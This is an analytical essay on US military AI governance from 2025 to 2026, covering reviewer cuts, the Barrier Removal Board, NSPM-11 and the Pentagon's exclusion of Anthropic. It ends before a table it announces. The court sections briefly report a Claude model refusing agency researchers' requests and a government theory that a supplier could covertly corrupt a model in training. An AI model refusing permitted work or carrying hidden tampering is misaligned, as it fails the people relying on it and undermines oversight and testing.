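The auditors also surveyed ten military organisations, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked an official from each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition software and AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Nine of the ten organisations had at least started to set up oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had at least started to set up oversight activities, according to Bot Mutiny. The answers about the projects themselves were less reassuring, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ.

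| Answer | Officials, out of ten | A less worrying explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 | Careful teams find more risks |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 | The tenets are guidance, and some projects were at an early stage |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 | The team may not have decided yet, or another office may be responsible |

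The figure of six may be the least alarming of the three. Any system that recognises targets has risks in operation, so the other four projects may deserve more attention, unless they are simple office tools. The figure of four is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) says that none of the requirements in these cases matched the tenets, a stronger claim than that the requirements as a whole were not aligned. Either mismatch could occur without an official refusing or waiving anything. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

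The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a clearer cause for concern. Target-recognition software can become less accurate when the enemy repaints its vehicles or the season changes, and people may discover this only by comparing its results with what was actually there. To make that comparison, a team has to arrange, preferably before deployment, to get data back from the field.

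Ten projects can't show how common any of these gaps are. Even if the auditors had chosen the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74% of all the Pentagon's AI projects (95% interval). They did not choose them at random, and Bot Mutiny notes that GAO itself says the survey does not generalise. The answers also came from people working on the projects, who might understate problems or not know about work done elsewhere. A small survey can still disprove a general claim, such as that every Pentagon AI project follows the tenets, because that takes only one counterexample and the auditors found four.

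The report also doesn't prove that political pressure caused the gaps. The council stopped meeting while Biden was still president. In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the Pentagon couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and a recommendation from that work was still open in 2026. Before blaming the present leadership for the seven vacancies, one would want to know how many of the posts were filled in January 2025 and whether anybody had since asked to hire and been refused. The strongest evidence that the leadership is responsible is that CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during the restructuring, which the leadership had decided on. But offices often freeze hiring when they reorganise, and this could have happened under leaders who were keen on review.

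The auditors recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets out who does what and how often it meets, and that it address the division's need for staff. They also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes these as specifying which organisations are responsible for which parts of the Pentagon's AI work, and giving somebody a deadline for identifying the AI workforce.

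The Pentagon replied by email that it agreed with both new recommendations. NPR confirmed on 22 October that the Pentagon had carried out neither, but eight days is too short to judge by, and its past record is more informative. According to a GAO letter of July 2026, reported by Legis1, the Pentagon had 1,567 open recommendations, 53 of them high priority. It had carried out 17 of the previous year's 79 priority recommendations, so its agreement has some value, but it may not act very soon.

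### The administration's case

Hegseth has argued that review takes too long. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, the month he issued his AI strategy, he said the Pentagon worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", as KJZZ reports. In his view, the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Someone who thinks China may field better autonomous weapons within a year or two has reason to worry more about delays in delivering drones than about incomplete paperwork. An unused review post also costs taxpayers nothing.

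The complaint about duplication also has some support outside the administration. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own organisation for operational testing, so several offices can review the same weapon's results. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing on the Pentagon's AI work in May 2025 that the department had plenty of people in charge but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", as Military Times reports. Merging offices could help clarify this. But Congress created the central test office because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons, so some of the repetition is deliberate. Hegseth could strengthen his case by publishing the internal review behind the May 2025 order, which would let legislators check whether the functions he cut were redundant.

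Speed and review also conflict less than Hegseth's speech implies. The Pentagon's 2022 plan presents responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, because troops hesitate to use systems they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. On that view, leaving seven of ten posts empty will slow the military down, though probably not until the first systems fail in the field.

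The administration's best argument is that voters elected Trump, and he can hardly direct the Pentagon if he has to keep lawyers and advisers he does not trust. Under Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong, a president may pick a more permissive lawyer, as long as the lawyer still tells him the risks. The principle justifies Storch's dismissal less well, because legislators, who are also elected, had passed a law requiring notice and reasons, and Trump ignored it.

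The argument is weaker still for the staff cuts. A later president can replace a top lawyer or an inspector general within months if the Senate agrees. It would take much longer to rebuild a test office whose analysts have found other jobs, or to recover what the civilian-harm specialists had learned about past strikes. Democratic Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote on 21 September 2026 of their "growing concern" that agencies were putting the adoption of AI ahead of governing it, but their letter did not require the Pentagon to hire anyone.

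## US military AI rules rewritten for speed in 2026

The staff cuts of 2025 left most of the reviewers' written rules in place, but in 2026 the Trump administration began rewriting them. Previously, anyone who wanted to field a weapon usually had to show that it was ready. The new documents shift part of the burden of proof to anyone who wants to wait. Officials who delay a project now often have to explain the delay in writing by a deadline.

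### The January strategy

Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), on 9 January. In it, he called military AI a race and argued that moving slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". He made the same argument at SpaceX that month. He did not define alignment, but the term usually means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

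This is hard to defend as a general rule, because the balance of risks depends on the system. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives the example of AI that generates contracts in hours instead of weeks. A bad draft does little harm if an official reads it before signing. But if recognition software mistakes a tractor for a tank, a drone may kill the driver before anyone notices the mistake.

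Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, certification, and authorizations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it can run on a military network). In the SpaceX speech, he said the Pentagon now treated barriers in testing and several other areas as "operational risks", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Some tests waste time, but Hegseth did not distinguish them from useful ones.

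Several of Hegseth's orders press military offices to move faster. The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, must arrange for suppliers' newest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. It must also rank AI projects by "speed and impact", but Hegseth ordered no similar ranking by accuracy. An office that denies the CDAO data must justify the denial to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. Military exercises that use too little AI may lose funding.

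The 30-day goal matters most for software that only recommends targets and so falls outside Directive 3000.09. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the US military used a language model in the Maven targeting system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Under the January strategy, commanders should have a new version of such a model within 30 days of its release, and no senior panel has to approve it as a weapon first.

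The target responds to a real problem. Kane and Chaudhry write that a single security authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and no Pentagon decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey reported one that took less than six months. Companies update their models every few months, so an approved version may be obsolete before anyone can use it.

Testers also have more work. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose most advanced models could run on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released four models a year and testers took 30 days over each, they would be evaluating two or three at any time. A useful evaluation also needs a baseline. In a 2024 Army evaluation, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts identified 84%. The software has probably improved since then, but there are no newer public figures.

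### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth also ordered Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. The board can waive requirements not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. The order does not require the board to give reasons, set an end date for a waiver or inform Congress.

Many of the checks on the tank-hunting drone are not required by statute. Hegseth did not list any of these that the board must keep, so some of the answers below are uncertain.

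| Requirement for the drone | Source | Can the board waive it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks must obey the law of war | Treaties and statutes | No |
| Operational testing before full-rate production, if the drone is a major programme | Statute | No |
| Legal review before fielding | Pentagon rules | Possibly |
| Approval by three senior officials, twice | Directive 3000.09 | Possibly, though the directive gives this waiver to the deputy secretary |

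A lawyer could argue that the board's general power does not override a directive that names a particular official to grant waivers. But the secretary of defense, who outranks the deputy secretary, signed the January memorandum.

Michael's position is awkward because he is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, but he also supervises the CDAO, receives its monthly reports on speed and is responsible for the waiver board. In the Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, the engineers who decide on waivers have no responsibility for the schedule.

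There seems to be no public record of anything the board has waived. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with removing non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but do not name any, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board has mostly abolished duplicate forms or has also excused weapons from safety tests.

The results so far suggest that rules were only part of what slowed the Pentagon down. Hegseth's strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects" and required each to give a first demonstration within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed that July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. The reasons are unknown, but Kane and Chaudhry point to shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data, which waiving rules would not fix.

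### Governance as an exception

Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which supplies Maven, argues for the board in a Hudson Institute article. He thinks that thousands of internal rules, none required by statute, are the main thing slowing the Pentagon. Palantir would gain from faster purchasing, but the claim is plausible. Officials add a rule after each mistake and seldom remove one, and eventually nobody can say what a given rule was meant to prevent. A board that hears every month from the people doing the work could find such rules.

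Sankar hopes the January strategy will give new leaders like Admiral Rickover their chance. Rickover put the first nuclear submarine to sea within about seven years of founding Naval Reactors, but he also set the safety standards and could refuse to let a reactor run. The strategy gives nobody a comparable power over AI.

Jessica Tillipman, a professor of procurement law at George Washington University, makes the opposite case in *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026). She argues that the strategy turns governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. If the Pentagon regards a test as a blocker rather than a baseline requirement, the burden of justification moves from the manager who wants to skip it to the tester who wants to keep it. This can change the outcome when nobody has strong evidence either way, which is common with a new weapon.

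According to Kirkland (2026) in *Professor*, Tillipman also noticed that the strategy mentions no compensating controls for waivers. A compensating control is a safeguard that replaces the one removed, such as the Navy's depth limit for uncertified submarines after *Thresher*.

Her third worry is staffing. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the Pentagon's procurement staff just as the strategy calls for them to use more judgement. An experienced contracting officer may know which test report is a formality and which one once revealed a serious fault, but a new one probably does not.

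Governance was always a somewhat weaker baseline than Tillipman's phrase implies. The deputy secretary could already waive the senior review of a weapon, and the Responsible AI tenets were not binding. But the old waiver required a request from a senior official and an urgent military need, whereas the board meets every month regardless of urgency.

### Memorandum 11

In his January speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. The Pentagon's 2020 principles had also required systems to be traceable, and governable enough for people to switch them off. President Trump restored similar requirements five months after the speech.

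The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, requires AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it still performs reasonably well in conditions its designers did not intend. It is steerable if engineers can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, and controllable if people can monitor and correct what it does.

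These definitions are sensible, and robustness is a demanding standard for a weapon because an enemy will look for conditions the designers did not intend. But the memorandum sets no minimum level for any of the four qualities. Kane and Chaudhry also point out that it names no office to check them and directs no money to the work. A reviewer who thought the drone was not robust enough could quote the president's definition but would gain no power to hold the drone back.

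Memorandum 11 also rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", including the framework that set minimum practices for high-impact uses and required a chief AI officer to justify each waiver in writing. The framework also banned taking humans out of the president's nuclear decisions, and the public text of Memorandum 11 contains no equivalent ban. But Trump ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, so some of these limits may have returned in documents the public cannot read.

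Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. It reports that the memorandum keeps Biden's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises both speed and responsible use. But accountability is a poor substitute for prior review. Punishing a commander after a bad strike does not help the people who died, and it is unfair if the commander could not have known that the software was unreliable.

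The memorandum also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it ordered plans for an AI test range. These measures may help reviewers, because an agreed method would make it harder for a programme manager to dismiss a failed test as one engineer's opinion.

The memorandum sets its strictest waiver conditions for suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. An exception can last no longer than a year, and the head of the agency must personally report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Michael's board can waive a testing requirement without meeting any of these conditions.

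### The overdue update to Directive 3000.09

Memorandum 11 also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December the press had not reported a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. If the 2023 directive is still in force, so are its two rounds of approval and the deputy secretary's waiver.

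The directive is vague about software changes, which is one good reason to revise it, and the pace of war may be another. According to Bloomberg, the April doctrine warns that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may force the US military to adopt "completely autonomous systems". Trump's order that Hegseth review the directive every year is also sensible, since the 2012 version stayed in force for a decade.

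The purpose of the update is less clear. According to the memorandum, the update should ensure the adoption of AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". This could mean that a weapon must never exceed its commander's orders, which would be a strict rule for engineers. It could also mean that field commanders, not officials in Washington, should decide when a weapon is ready.

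The provisions to compare with the 2023 text are those on who must approve a weapon, which weapons are exempt, which changes need a new approval and who can grant a waiver. Tan's proposal to update the definitions without completely rewriting them would leave most of these provisions unchanged. Some commanders may also want to keep them. The Associated Press reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". The tests that the directive requires before fielding are one of the main ways to gain that confidence.

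### Counting the cost of saying no

The counter-drone memorandum of 28 September is the clearest example of the new approach. It calls for ten-day legal reviews and for signed refusals, sent to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones. If the 30-day limit passes without a response, the weapon still needs approval.

Much of the memorandum is reasonable. According to ExecutiveGov, each approval step must have an owner, a deadline and a route for appeals. If tests point to low or manageable risk, officials must give interim or time-limited permission while the paperwork continues. They must also use evidence another service has gathered for commanders facing the same threat. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, no longer needs an extensive legal review.

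However, the task force has a great deal of influence over the reviews. Its job is to get counter-drone weapons into use, yet it also coordinates their safety reviews and receives the signed refusals. Since the November correction, completed legal reviews also pass through its legal adviser. Vincent reported that the same correction removed a sentence giving a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating a fielding review. The removal may only tidy the organisation chart, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain it.

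A simple calculation shows what happens when only refusals go on record. Suppose an official must decide whether a base can use a jammer that might disrupt the navigation of passing airliners. If he refuses, the paperwork and harm to his reputation amount to a loss of R. If he approves and an accident follows, he loses L, and he thinks the chance of that accident is p. If he considers only his own interests, he refuses when p × L is greater than R, or equivalently when p is greater than R/L. The numbers in the table are invented.

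| What the Pentagon records as a risk | R | L | He refuses if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither decision | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Refusals only | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Refusals and approvals | 4 | 400 | 1% |

If he thinks the chance of an accident is 3%, he refuses the jammer when nobody records either decision but approves it when only refusals are recorded, even though the jammer is no safer. Recording approvals too makes him easier to blame for an accident, and with these numbers that restores the original cut-off of 1%. A cut-off of 4% could be better if hostile drones attack the base every week, but someone should have to argue for it openly.

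The memorandum directs commanders to weigh the risk of using a weapon alongside the risk of delay. Approvals also create some paperwork, but officials have to record only delays and denials as risks. A senior leader who reads those records will therefore see a list of the officials who delayed or denied approval.

A symmetrical rule would also make the approving official sign a short statement of the evidence for the weapon and the tests skipped. A year later, the task force would report how many approved weapons had caused accidents and how many drones had got through where officials had refused a weapon. Leaders, who can now look only for officials who are too cautious, could then also identify those who are too lax.

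The chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security can waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. That power is very broad, but the officer must document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver. The Pentagon could go further and require written reasons for refusals as well as waivers.

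### A command that tests its own weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. He put Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, in charge of planning it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin work by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

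The plan puts testing close to the people who want the drones in service. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, West's office is the one to watch for technology development and developmental testing, in which engineers check that a design works, while a joint task force will probably handle operational testing, training and deployment. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and its own authority over operational tests.

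This has advantages. Troops who will use a drone know field conditions and can report a fault to the engineers the same day. They also have good reason to want an honest answer about whether the drone flies far enough or crashes too often, because they will suffer if it fails.

A command that tests its own weapons may be quite strict about range and reliability but much less strict about harm to civilians, because it has less reason to look hard for mistakes that mostly hurt other people. If a drone attacks a farmer's tractor, for example, the farmer suffers most of the harm. Naval Reactors also judged the safety of its own machinery, but a reactor accident would have killed the Navy's own sailors first.

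An organisation that controls its tests can also pass a bad weapon without falsifying anything. Suppose the drone makes so many errors that it has only a 20% chance of passing a series of trials. If the command can repeat the series until the drone passes, the drone's chance of passing within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The engineers may believe that a technical problem spoiled each failed series. An outside tester would ask to see all the results.

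The Pentagon's director of operational testing could do that for a major programme. But a programme of cheap drones may be too small to count as major unless the director chooses to include it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the director's office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since Hegseth halved its staff. Congress could reduce the problem by letting the new command run its own tests but requiring it to send all the raw data to the director, who would decide when testing was complete.

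Congress might not create the command. Section 917 is only in the Senate version, and the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts about the plan, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Sources also disagree about how much the Pentagon needs from Congress. Vincent writes that such a command must be authorised by statute, while National Law Review says the president may establish one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may still require legislation.

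In a memo of 30 November, West's planning team noted that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He cannot delegate powers that the law gives to the director of operational testing, but he can probably give the new organisation much of the testing that the armed services now do under Pentagon policy.

### Faster review or empty review

On a favourable reading, the new rules mainly stop officials from checking the same thing twice. If the Army has tested a drone in the desert and the Marines want to use the same version there, a second trial adds little. The Army's results would be much weaker evidence of how well the drone recognises tanks in a snowy forest. The counter-drone memorandum allows for such differences, but somebody still has to notice when a software update has made the drone different from the version that was tested.

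Kane and Chaudhry suggest a way to speed up some reviews without weakening others. A security authorisation shows whether software would endanger the network it runs on, and they would make provisional authorisations the default because the software changes so quickly. A capability evaluation shows whether the software does what its supplier claims, and they want this check to stay separate and independent however fast security approval becomes. Hegseth's strategy calls for removing blockers in both kinds of review without distinguishing between them.

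On a less favourable reading, officials will still sign all the forms, but reviewers will catch few problems. A lawyer with ten days and 30 other requests may approve whatever looks familiar, especially if a refusal has to go to the task force that wants the weapon. The Pentagon could address this concern by publishing how many requests its reviewers refuse and how many requirements the board waives.

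The administration has also written at least one strict rule. In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued an instruction on software that developers write with AI, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security, and developers must record the models and important datasets they used. Davies presented the instruction as a way to deliver software faster, so some Pentagon leaders evidently think that review and record-keeping are compatible with speed. But the instruction is also a non-statutory requirement, and Michael's board may be able to waive it.

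## When suppliers and their staff refuse military uses, 2018–2026

The Pentagon can waive its rules and replace its lawyers, but it buys most of its advanced AI from private companies whose engineers do not have to do military work. These companies and their staff can therefore slow a military project by refusing to work on it, declining to sell a model for it, or selling the model on terms that forbid certain uses. Governments have usually responded by finding another supplier. In 2026 the Trump administration went further, responding to a company's refusal by barring it from military contracts.

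### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had far more drone video than they could watch. Google supplied software that picked out vehicles and other objects in the footage. Many of its employees learned of the contract only in early 2018, and that April more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Google said the software only flagged images for people to examine.

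In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Days later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons. The employees had no formal authority over the contract. But Google was competing for a small number of AI researchers, and losing even a few good teams could have cost it more than the contract, which was reportedly worth about $9 million at first.

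Maven continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. The protest may have delayed the programme, but nobody has published an estimate of the delay. It probably did more to strengthen safety and ethics review than to stop Maven, since the Pentagon asked for its first ethical principles for AI soon afterwards.

Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and two of its executives wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Protesting had also become riskier for staff. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Even so, more than 100 workers asked the company's chief scientist in February 2026 to limit military uses of its Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a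 God complex* (2026).

### The demand for any lawful use

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a contract cannot forbid a use the law allows, even if it thinks its model is unfit for the job.

The word "lawful" leaves the Pentagon considerable freedom. No treaty or federal statute bans autonomous weapons as such, and the main American limits on them are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Its own lawyers also judge beforehand whether a use is lawful.

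The demand led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude could run on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The company gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

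Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He thought current models were "simply not reliable enough" for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that he had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

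A test engineer might raise the first objection, and would drop it if the models improved. The second is a political judgement that legislators would normally make, but Congress had not settled the question.

The restrictions gave Anthropic very little control in practice. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so it might have learned of a breach of the terms from the press. It also could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. Its main technical influence came before delivery, when engineers could train the model to refuse certain requests.

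### The order to stop using Claude

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no other supplier had ever raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger and a necessity.

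At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and called his decision final.

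Before such a decision, the statute Hegseth relied on, section 3252 of Title 10, requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. On 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the four-page analysis supporting it. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Two other senior officials had recommended it, but they could hardly have advised against a decision he had already publicly called final.

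On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. They did not reach one.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had in fact designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Blocked the orders of 27 February and the section 3252 designation for the time being |
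| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the second designation during the case |
| 27 August | California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and made the block permanent |
| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second designation, two to one |

Section 3252 applies only to an "adversary" that might sabotage a military system, and the California case depended on whether Anthropic was one. By August the government had dropped its claim that the company could disable Claude during an operation. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that the company planned to do this, and noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

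Lin also ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's analysis had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk had grown. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The judges in Washington were more reluctant to interfere. In April they refused to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon buys AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It also held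 that the Pentagon's failure to follow the act's procedures before acting was harmless error.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. Both look weaker as evidence in Lin's account. The researchers were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second incident appears to be a remark by an unnamed executive to a contractor, after which Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

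The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that public criticism had led to the punishment, while the Washington majority attributed it to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent.

The majority was right that a supplier can shape a model's behaviour during training and that tests may not reveal everything. But every AI company trains its models, so the same reasoning could justify excluding any of them. Anthropic made a similar argument in October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

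Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November, the press had reported neither a decision nor a settlement.

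For now, the California ruling stops the government from enforcing the wider ban, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record.

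### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, and barred using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff, but he was criticising a competitor, and OpenAI did get written limits on the same two subjects.

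Anthropic and OpenAI seem to differ mainly on who sets the limit on weapons. Anthropic wanted to decide itself that Claude was unfit for fully autonomous weapons, while OpenAI's limit depended on the government's rules. OpenAI said its contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing. If a court read the contract differently, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by rewriting Directive 3000.09.

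Other companies soon gave the Pentagon more choice, and by May eight could run models on its most secret networks.

### The supplier clauses of Memorandum 11

In June Trump responded to the dispute with a general policy, Memorandum 11, which is meant to prevent suppliers from disabling or restricting AI systems that national security agencies depend on. Companies that repeatedly defy it must lose their contracts, though an agency might use an exception of up to a year if no other company sold a comparable system.

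Governments have good reason to stop suppliers from disabling systems, because a commander cannot risk having software switched off during a battle. Suppliers do sometimes withdraw services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

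A restriction written into a contract is less dangerous to the buyer, who knows about it before signing and can choose another supplier. A safety warning is different from a restriction. If the supplier of the tank-hunting drone's recognition software discovers that the latest version mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, the Pentagon may reasonably refuse to let the company switch off every drone, but it should want to hear about the fault at once. A company worried about losing its contract may hesitate to report the fault, so the rules should state that safety warnings do not count against a supplier.

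### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters cannot remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. If a company's product becomes essential, its terms of service can limit what an elected government does, even though the company is not responsible for defending the country. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An officer facing an attack might then have to wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies, but having to make even an occasional call like this would worry a commander.

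Anyone who supports a company's right to restrict military uses has to accept that other companies will choose different restrictions, some for less sympathetic reasons. A supplier with factories in China, for example, might forbid the use of its models to defend Taiwan.

The case for the supplier is that refusing a sale leaves the decision with the government, which can buy elsewhere or build its own system. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and could choose another supplier. The company that trained a model also knows a good deal about how it fails. Similarly, an engine manufacturer that won't certify an engine above a certain temperature is not making defence policy, and the air force can buy a different engine.

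There is more agreement here than the public statements suggest. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, criticises Lin's ruling but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier.

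It is harder to settle how far the government may go against a supplier after deciding not to buy from it. Hegseth's order of 27 February would have cut Anthropic off from military contractors even for work unrelated to the military, far more than the Pentagon needed to protect its systems. The designation upheld in Washington is narrower and easier to defend, but the government still has to explain why ending its contracts would not have been enough.

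### When refusal has force

A supplier's refusal matters most when the government has no other supplier. Suppose each supplier decides independently and has the same chance of refusing a particular use. The Pentagon then fails to find a supplier only if all of them refuse. The chances in the table are invented.

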